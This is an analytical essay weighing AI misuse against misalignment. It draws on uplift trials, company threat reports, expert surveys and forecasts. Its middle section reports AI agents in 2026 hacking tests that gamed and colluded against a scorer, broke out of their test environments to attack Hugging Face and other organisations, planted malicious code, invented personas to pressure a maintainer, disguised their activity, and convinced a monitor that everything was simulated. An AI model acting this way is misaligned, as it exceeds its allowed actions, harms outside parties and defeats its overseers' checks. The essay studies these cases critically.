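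In biology, whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on whether an attack has already happened. Before an attack, the difficulty of the work favours defenders, because a mistake at any stage can end the attacker's project. Once a contagious disease is spreading, Amodei argues, the attacker has the advantage.

AI helps defenders in biology too. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates teamed up with specialists in using AI to design a strategy against an engineered crop disease. Three of the teams had no expert in plant disease. The teams with an expert did slightly better overall, but the best team without an expert beat one of them on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This was another exercise on paper, however, and turning a plan into a working defence takes at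 least as long as turning one into a weapon. A vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured, and a better plan shortens that process only a little.

Companies can give defenders an advantage over attackers by choosing who gets their strongest systems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong restrictions on hacking and biology. Organisations that do defensive security work or medical research can apply for Mythos.

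This gives defenders a head start until attackers have something equally good. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that public models trail the best ones by a few months at most, the head start helps more in cybersecurity than in biology. A few months is enough time to repair a lot of software, if maintainers can keep up, but not to build a national system for detecting new diseases.

### What the evidence leaves out about motive

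None of these trials, company assessments or threat reports describes a mass-casualty biological attack carried out with AI's help. This is only somewhat reassuring, because successful biological attacks were very rare before AI, so a threefold increase in the risk could go unnoticed for decades.

The novice trial could not measure whether anyone would want to make a weapon or would keep at it. The researchers paid the volunteers by the hour, with a bonus for completing the programme, and most attended nearly all of the sessions. An angry person working alone would have no such incentives, and Amodei himself concedes that lack of patience is one of the obstacles.

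Anthropic's September report gives more direct evidence about the people who use AI for risky biology, and they are nothing like Amodei's disturbed loner. All five of its biological cases involve working scientists or services that gave them access to Claude. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu, but filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, which gave mostly clerical help. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

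Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it regards as adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company presents its cases as evidence that such institutions want to use its models for sensitive research, but says they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. At most, the cases support fears about state weapons programmes, which CNAS considered unlikely to produce a large attack in the near term.

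Motive is much easier to establish outside biology. Extortionists want money and spies want secrets, so they have an obvious reason to use AI if it works. The same report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. It had hostile aims, equipment and expertise before it had AI, as did most of the hackers in the report.

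The best evidence that AI strengthens attackers comes from theft, espionage and conventional weapons, but the argument that misuse could kill millions rests mainly on biology, where measured uplift for novices is modest and uncertain. Counting the novices who ask AI models for help with biological weapons would add only a little evidence, because many of them would be students, novelists or people testing the filters, and the count would miss attackers who ran open-weight models on their own computers.

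## The 2026 incidents with AI agents and who changed their view

In most of the attacks that Anthropic reported in September 2026, people chose the victims. But that summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government also disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skill, although nobody had ordered the attacks. The known damage was small. These incidents resembled the hypothetical case of a research firm whose agent breaks into a hospital to meet a deadline, and people who had played down misalignment had to explain them or change their minds.

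### What the agents did

The largest attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which OpenAI asked each agent to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. To prove success, the agent had to bring back a "flag", a piece of data from inside. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in. On 8 July 2026 an agent with one of these tasks found a way to leave messages for other agents, although OpenAI had meant to keep them all isolated. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated together with Redwood Research.

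Most of the messages were about cheating. Within four hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce one for any task, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. Submitting those flags would probably have been enough to pass. But the agents had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they set out to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks.

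OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR's counts are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigators examined.

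Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. In all four, the testers had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, copied its user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped once it identified the accounts as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations'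 systems after failing to find a way to abort its task.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave the models internet access in its own test to see what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

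### Misaligned models or badly built tests?

Nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or the institute intended these attacks, so they fit the definition of misalignment. But most of the blame might still belong to the testers. A soldier who fires live rounds in an exercise has done nothing wrong if his officers told him they were blanks. Anthropic took roughly this view at first. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures. It also told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of "misaligned goals". It later backed away from that letter, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

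Anthropic's own experiments then supported the opposite view. Its researchers edited the evidence available to Mythos 5 and restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same evidence piece by piece without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way allowed it to carry on.

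Opus 4.7 had a milder fault. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe a similar experiment at UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the original run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited the summary of its earlier work, and let it continue in a simulation. Each edit added a sign that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but even after 16 edits it still attacked in every sample.

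The researchers then added a section explicitly forbidding the model to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. The prohibition clearly helped a lot, which supports the view that the testers should have given one. The result also shows that Mythos 5 could refrain from attacking, and that evidence of harm to a real person wasn't enough to make it do so.

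Mythos 5 was the worst case but not the only one. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they stated, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people. This is a problem for anyone who judges a model by its answers to questions about right and wrong. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not indicate misalignment this severe.

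### How much the incidents prove

The testers had asked the agents to hack something and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Anthropic believes the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, the version it sells to the public, would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. UK AISI found no real-world harm from its own test and no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

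These are good reasons not to expect a customer's chatbot to attack anyone, but they apply less inside AI companies, where researchers work with unreleased models, sometimes without filters. UK AISI concluded that harm may now come from capable agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting", and not only from people who misuse public models. Filters also offer little protection with open-weight models, and UK AISI found that two recent ones were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

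The agents had a narrow aim, to pass a test, and METR found that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of it. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything in its own four incidents. The British case was worse because Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity when someone challenged the malicious code in public. But it was still trying to solve the challenge it had been given.

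The agents tried so hard to succeed that they broke obvious rules. This is much closer to Barak's bounded misalignment, and none of it is deceptive alignment of the kind that Shah and colleagues feared most. The incidents therefore support Barak's description of how AI fails. But 700 agents attacked a company for a test score, which shows how serious a bounded failure can be.

They are harder to reconcile with his hope that AI can supervise AI, which assumes that models without a shared secret goal won't cover for each other. The ExploitGym agents had no secret goal at first, yet they started cooperating within hours of finding each other, because the same scorer would judge them all. A monitor has a different job and may well lack that motive, but it can also fail without colluding. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the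 model's reasoning convinced the monitor that everything was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

The incidents also lend some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Their plan relies on limiting what AI systems can reach, and Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet. But they also expected organisations to apply such controls, and two leading AI companies and a government institute that studies AI risk failed to do so. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, and UK AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

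The incidents show that agents do sometimes attack real targets unasked, in large numbers and with some organisation, so anyone who thought this was fantasy was wrong. A failed attempt to cheat on a test is weak evidence about whether such agents could ever take lasting control away from people. Deliberate misuse has still done more harm so far, as the data thefts in Anthropic's threat report show.

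### A low risk that depends on weak models

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes as "very low, but not fully negligible". It also noted that Anthropic's main safety policy had so far come into force mostly to deal with human misuse. By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment to "low", according to the security blog ai.rud.is, which described the company's new report in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

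METR reviewed that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the company's report was far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

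METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR's conclusions are unflattering, so the veto probably did little to soften them.

A risk that is low because a system is too weak to do much harm will rise as the system improves, unless its makers also get better at aligning or containing it. Amodei said much the same about biological misuse in 2023. Companies responded to the danger of biological misuse with filters and tests, but Anthropic has only just begun to design tests around the kind of behaviour it saw in July. METR's judgment therefore gives some support to those who rank misuse first because it is the nearer danger, but little reason to expect that ranking to last.

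How long it lasts depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Amodei's two reasons to slow down

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. First, he says AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors, and this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. Second, he points to the Hugging Face attack and thinks that a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused catastrophic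 damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Neither of these reasons is misuse, although misuse was his top priority for testing when he spoke to the Senate in July 2023. He also said then that the dangers from autonomous AI might not be much more than two to three years away, and the agents attacked Hugging Face almost exactly three years later. He had always ordered his priorities largely by timing, so he could reorder them without admitting he had been wrong about the danger.

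Amodei also defends his earlier opposition to a slowdown. He writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone. Using the extra time to study alignment would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

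This is a reasonable account of why a pause would have done little for alignment research, but it is less convincing about the other uses of the extra time. The first step in his plan is for every leading AI company to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and governments could have worked out rules for that in 2023 without capable agents to study. The other two steps, coordination among companies in democracies and then agreement with authoritarian governments, would probably take years of negotiation however capable the models are.

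His forecast assumes that agents will become more capable without becoming better behaved, and the evidence on that is mixed. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But UK AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

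Simulations are also becoming less reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main experiments because it too often recognised that the situation was simulated. They suspect that Opus 5.5, the only model in their comparison that did not attack, did well partly because it noticed that its alignment might be under test. If so, nobody yet knows how much of the improvement would hold outside a test.

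Amodei still fears misuse. His September essay lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the serious risks. In October, replying to a critic, he defended Anthropic's strict filters on biology and called biological misuse "a very serious threat", as Mowshowitz reports. He never says misalignment is now the greater danger. But if a catastrophic swarm could be less than a year away, misuse no longer clearly outranks misalignment on the measure he used in 2023, which combined imminence and severity.

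The only thing the essay committed Anthropic to do alone was admit the evaluators. The company has not slowed down, and in November it was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). This isn't quite a broken promise, because Amodei's plan depends on rivals slowing down too. Still, a call for everyone to slow down requires very little of a company until the others agree, so it is weaker evidence of alarm than a decision to slow down alone would have been.

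### Altman, Das and other reactions

Sam Altman also spoke up in September. ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) lists him among the executives who called for a slowdown, and quotes him acknowledging that AI could go "very badly". Fourteen months earlier he had ranked misuse ahead of loss of control. He was now prepared to sound more worried in public, but "very badly" could describe either danger, so the quote doesn't show that he had changed that ranking.

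After the incidents, Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on AI and cybersecurity, told ABC that existential risk was getting more attention than its likelihood justified. He said he had not yet seen a compelling argument for how it "could materially happen", and found it "more plausible" that a malevolent person would ask AI how to make a biological agent or another weapon and then release it.

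Das's main reason is that chips, data centres and good training data are scarce, which makes it hard for a model to improve itself until it escapes human control. That is a real objection to Amodei's first reason for slowing down but a weaker one to his second, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no runaway improvement, and the botnet Amodei describes would need only somewhat better hackers. Such a botnet would do enormous damage without killing everyone, so Das could accept that it is possible and still doubt that AI will cause extinction. The misuse scenario Das emphasises also faces a practical obstacle, because asking for instructions is easy but most novices in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models failed at the core tasks even with AI help.

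Other specialists ABC interviewed were more worried about the agents. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, suggested that vague instructions might next time lead a swarm to attack hospitals instead of Hugging Face. Peter Slattery of MIT found it somewhat plausible that AI could escape human control but stressed how uncertain the self-improvement loop was. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the people who investigated the attack for METR and Redwood called it a major warning shot and possibly "the last one we get". That was a personal view, and it is compatible with METR's later finding that Anthropic's July models posed low risk, because a warning shot by definition does little harm.

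Scott Aaronson came closest to reversing his ranking of misuse above misalignment when he conceded in September that Yudkowsky, who mainly fears misaligned AI, had been right. Bill Gates changed his view less in August, when he placed loss of control alongside the other urgent risks.

### Who moved and who did not

Someone can become more worried about misalignment and still consider misuse the greater danger. For example, a person who put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% from misuse and 0.1% from misalignment might raise the misalignment figure to 1% after the Hugging Face attack. That would be a tenfold increase, but misuse would still rank first. Only a statement that compares the two dangers can show that someone's ranking has changed, and hardly anyone who warned of misuse has made one since July.

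Several well-known positions also predate the disclosures. Kapoor and Narayanan published their reply to Derek Thompson in June 2026, a month before the attack, and LeCun criticised extinction warnings in May. Those statements show that neither view had softened by early summer, but they were not responses to the incidents. Eric Schmidt had already added loss of control to his concerns in 2025, in the strategy he wrote with Hendrycks and Wang, so the incidents did not cause his shift.

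| Who | Earlier position | Later position | Reason for the later position | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | July 2023: misuse first, on imminence and severity | September 2026: slow down AI; misuse still serious | AI is speeding up AI research, and agents attacked Hugging Face | Added concern; no new ranking stated |
| Altman | January 2023 and July 2025: misuse ahead of AI that resists control | September 2026: AI could go "very badly" | The phrase gives none | More alarm; no new ranking stated |
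| Gates | March 2023: loss of control real but no more urgent than before | August 2026: loss of control among the urgent risks, with jobs first | It came years sooner than he expected | Added concern |
| Aaronson | March 2023: about a 2% chance that the AI race is central to human extinction | September 2026: Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge | He concedes that he was wrong, after the incidents and AI's results in mathematics | Closest to a changed ranking |
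| Schmidt | February 2025: hostile states and a new "Bin Laden" | March 2025: loss of control likely if AI research runs itself at full speed | Developers could not safely test the later stages | Added concern, before the incidents |
| UK AISI | February 2025: misuse in its publicity, loss of control within its remit | August 2026: unintended action by agents is a source of harm alongside misuse | Its own test | Added emphasis |
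| Das | – | September 2026: a biological attack by a person is "more plausible" than rogue AI | Scarce chips and data; no convincing path to catastrophe | Misuse first after the incidents |
| Hassabis | June 2025: bad actors and uncontrolled AI both important | 2026: the race between companies | Companies that take time over safety lose ground | New emphasis; never a ranking |
| Barak | November 2022: AI won't take over, because intelligence helps less with long-term plans | July 2026: misalignment is "bounded", and a bad outcome would have several causes | Capable models still don't seem to scheme | New reasons; no ranking |
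| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025: catastrophic misalignment is the most speculative risk | June 2026: still against extraordinary intervention | Better defences work whatever AI does | None by June 2026 |
| LeCun | 2023: escape from human control is "preposterously ridiculous" | May 2026: extinction warnings are "extremely destructive" | They frighten young people, and executives gain from them | None by May 2026 |

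## How many experts rank misuse first: surveys and forecasts

Altman, Das and, in 2023, Amodei put misuse first, but the views of a few well-known people don't show what experts in general believe. The best survey evidence is from late 2025, when specialists in AI risk who judged both dangers thought a catastrophe from misuse by 2030 slightly more likely than one from misalignment. The survey did not find that most of them rank misuse first. In mid-2026, a separate panel of experts and forecasters most often expected a smaller AI disaster to come from cyberattacks or plain errors.

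### The MIT survey

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed one panel about 24 AI risks, including misuse and misalignment. Few earlier surveys had compared AI risks with each other this way. The researchers, mostly at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts on the panel, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

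The item closest to catastrophic misuse was "weapons and cyberattacks", which covered people using AI to build malware, develop weapons or cause mass harm with them. The misalignment item described AI that acts against human goals or values, especially those of its designers or users. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that nobody adds safeguards, and again assuming that governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts.

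| Question | Weapons and cyberattacks | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | 21% | About 17% |
| The same, with practical safeguards | 12% | 9% |
| Share of experts naming it among their three greatest concerns | 26.8% | Outside the top five, so no more than 21.6% |

Misuse comes first in every row. On the last question, "weapons and cyberattacks" was the most chosen of the 24 risks. If the experts had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% of the panel would have chosen each risk, roughly half the share that chose this one. Nearly three quarters of the experts left it out of their top three. An expert could also choose both misuse and misalignment without indicating which was worse.

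The question about concerns has an advantage over the others because everyone could choose from the whole list, whereas experts estimated probabilities only for risks they claimed to know about. Saeri and colleagues report that 125 people claimed expertise in misalignment and only 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, so the lead for misuse did not come from a surplus of weapons specialists on the panel.

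### A lead of four points

The gap between 21% and 17% is weak evidence for ranking one danger above the other. The 95% range for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the misalignment figure. The two figures also come from different, though probably overlapping, groups of people. If specialists tend to exaggerate the danger they study, the order depends partly on which specialists exaggerate more.

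An average doesn't show how many experts hold a view. Ten experts would average 17% if each gave misalignment a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, but also if two gave it 81% and eight gave it 1%. In the second case, most of the group would consider misalignment a minor danger. The panel may well have been divided in some such way, because Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no past record, such as misalignment. Counting the experts who rank misuse first would require comparing the answers of each expert who judged both risks. The researchers have published their data, so this may be possible.

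The survey also measures likelihood much better than severity. Its top level has no ceiling, so a pandemic that kills two million people and an AI takeover that kills everyone both count as catastrophic. Taken at face value, the figures make a misuse catastrophe about 1.24 times as likely as a misalignment catastrophe (21 divided by 17). Someone who ranks dangers by expected harm would put misalignment first if its catastrophes were, on average, more than about a quarter worse than those from misuse. Most people who fear AI takeover think the gap is much larger.

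The five-year horizon also favours misuse, because many people who fear misalignment expect its worst effects to come later. The last round ended eight months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and nobody has yet repeated the survey to see whether the attack changed the ranking.

Safeguards make little difference to the comparison. Experts thought practical measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, a fall of 43%, and from about 17% to 9% for misalignment, a fall of 47%. These estimates do not support giving misuse priority on the grounds that people can do more about it. They are also weak evidence, because the survey left each expert to imagine what the safeguards would be.

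### How the list of risks shapes the answer

The risk with the highest chance of catastrophe, at 21.5%, was "dangerous capabilities", a category separate from both misuse and misalignment. It covers AI that is good at things like deception, hacking or designing weapons, whether a person or the AI itself uses those abilities to do harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone to make a biological weapon could belong under this heading as well as under weapons and cyberattacks. An expert who agreed with Ngo that misuse and misalignment are merging could reasonably have treated dangerous capabilities as the main danger.

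Misuse is also split across several items on the list. Besides weapons and cyberattacks, the section on malicious actors has separate items for fraud and for disinformation and surveillance, and 22.1% of the panel put disinformation and surveillance among their top concerns. The fear of losing control is split too. One anonymous expert worried that people would come to depend on millions of AI agents whose combined behaviour nobody had foreseen, and could no longer turn them off. The expert named three items for this: loss of human agency, risks from many interacting agents, and misalignment. A single "loss of control" item might have received more votes than any of the three, and a single item for all deliberate misuse would probably have received more than weapons and cyberattacks did.

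The result for power is similarly hard to interpret. "Power centralization" had an 18% chance of catastrophe and came second among the experts' concerns, with 23.5%. The item covered the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as the seizure of power that Amodei and Davidson warn about. It would include a company that grew enormously rich from AI without trying to seize power, so some of these experts may have had inequality in mind.

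People who rated the same item sometimes had very different events in mind. One illustrated misalignment with a coding agent that deleted a company's database, at a cost of perhaps thousands of dollars, and then imagined an agent in a laboratory accidentally creating a virus that kills humanity. Another expected models by 2030 to complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought misaligned ones could attack critical infrastructure before anyone noticed. A third, quoted in the summary the panel read, objected that harm comes from the human values built into a model, because AI has no goals of its own.

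The weapons item is just as broad, ranging from a lone attacker with a commercial chatbot to a government's autonomous weapons programme. The 21% therefore covers more than the biological attack that Amodei describes. It may partly reflect ordinary wars in which armies use AI, and cyberattacks that cost more than $100 billion but kill few people.

The survey's list of the five most severe risks ranks them by average severity on the five-point scale. Misalignment is not on the list, so press summaries could easily give the impression that experts barely worry about it. Experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, well below their figure for misalignment, but it made the list because they expected it to cause a good deal of lesser harm. Ranking by average severity makes sense for a government that has to deal with every kind of harm, but it gives little weight to the extreme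 outcomes that this dispute is about.

### What forecasters expect

Specialists in AI risk know the subject, but few have shown that they can predict events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that also included superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. When the institute set up the panel in 2025, the panel included 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public, and experts in fields such as AI policy and economics.

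The panel estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Panelists most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, or from a cyberattack. Military systems that use AI came next. Transport accidents and "deliberate human weaponization of AI" were less common answers.

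That order is hard to interpret, but it does not clearly put misuse first. Infrastructure errors fall under what Shah and colleagues call mistakes. Cyberattacks are usually deliberate, so separating them from weaponization is odd, and combining the two might put misuse first. However, a month after the survey closed, the attack on Hugging Face showed that cyberattacks can also come from misaligned agents.

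The panel also considered a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. In that fast scenario, the median expert attributed to AI about two thirds of the total risk, from all causes, of a disaster this deadly this century.

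These forecasts combine every way AI could kill that many people, so they can't be used to rank misuse against misalignment. Any such ranking would depend on the threshold. Ten per cent of humanity is more than 800 million people. A biological attack that killed 10 million would be the worst act of terrorism in history but wouldn't count, while a successful AI takeover might well count. Many more cases of misuse would meet the MIT threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion. Part of the apparent disagreement over which danger is greater may therefore come from different definitions of catastrophe.

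The institute's other forecasts suggest how much misuse the panel expects short of mass death. In 2025 the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses fast. If progress is fast, the panel also sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters who expected more such cases argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. This is some reason to take the seizure of power seriously, but a country can lose its democracy without a coup by AI, and can sometimes recover it.

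### Specialists and superforecasters

Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those tournaments defined a catastrophe as requiring about 800 million deaths, which explains part of the gap between their estimates and the MIT panel's 21%, but probably not all of it.

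The institute's question about smaller disasters allows a closer comparison. Its experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a one in four chance it will happen by 2031. That implies a chance of roughly 15% by 2031 for the experts (0.62 × 0.25) and about 17% for the superforecasters. These figures cover any AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Yet the MIT panel gave 21% to weapons and cyberattacks alone, with the same financial threshold but a threshold of one million deaths. The questions differ in other ways, and multiplying medians is crude, but the MIT figures look too high to use as forecasts.

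Even with practical safeguards, the MIT panel gave environmental harm from AI a 12% chance of being catastrophic by 2030, the same chance it gave weapons and cyberattacks. Only 34 people claimed expertise in that risk, the fewest for any item. They seem likely to have been especially alarmed about their own subject, and the same could be true of the people who rated misuse and misalignment.

There is no particular reason to expect everyone to exaggerate by the same factor, so the order of the risks could be wrong. Specialists can check estimates of cybercrime against past cases, but AI takeover has none, so they could be much further off about misalignment, in either direction.

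Superforecasters, however, gave the smaller disaster a higher chance than the experts did, and twice the chance that the public gave it. They tend to doubt that harm will reach the most extreme levels. That doubt probably favours ranking misuse as the more likely danger, since misuse can do great damage without ending civilisation, but the institute's figures don't show whether it does.

### Whose views the surveys capture

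The MIT panel includes few of the people who dominate the public argument. Among those who gave an employer, nine worked for a frontier AI company, 12 for a government, and 102 for universities. The panel therefore provides very little evidence about whether Altman or Matheny is typical of his profession. The researchers could track invitations for only part of the panel. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or were recruited through professional networks. People who choose to answer questions about AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who don't, but it is less clear which risk they would rank first.

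Older surveys covered other groups but used different questions. In 2021 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked AI safety researchers only about scenarios for an existential catastrophe. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, machine learning authors rated how much concern several scenarios deserved. A person may be very concerned about an unlikely event if it would be terrible or nobody is preparing for it, so these ratings don't measure probability. Both surveys were also done before AI agents had attacked anyone without being told to, so they can't show which danger these researchers would put first now.
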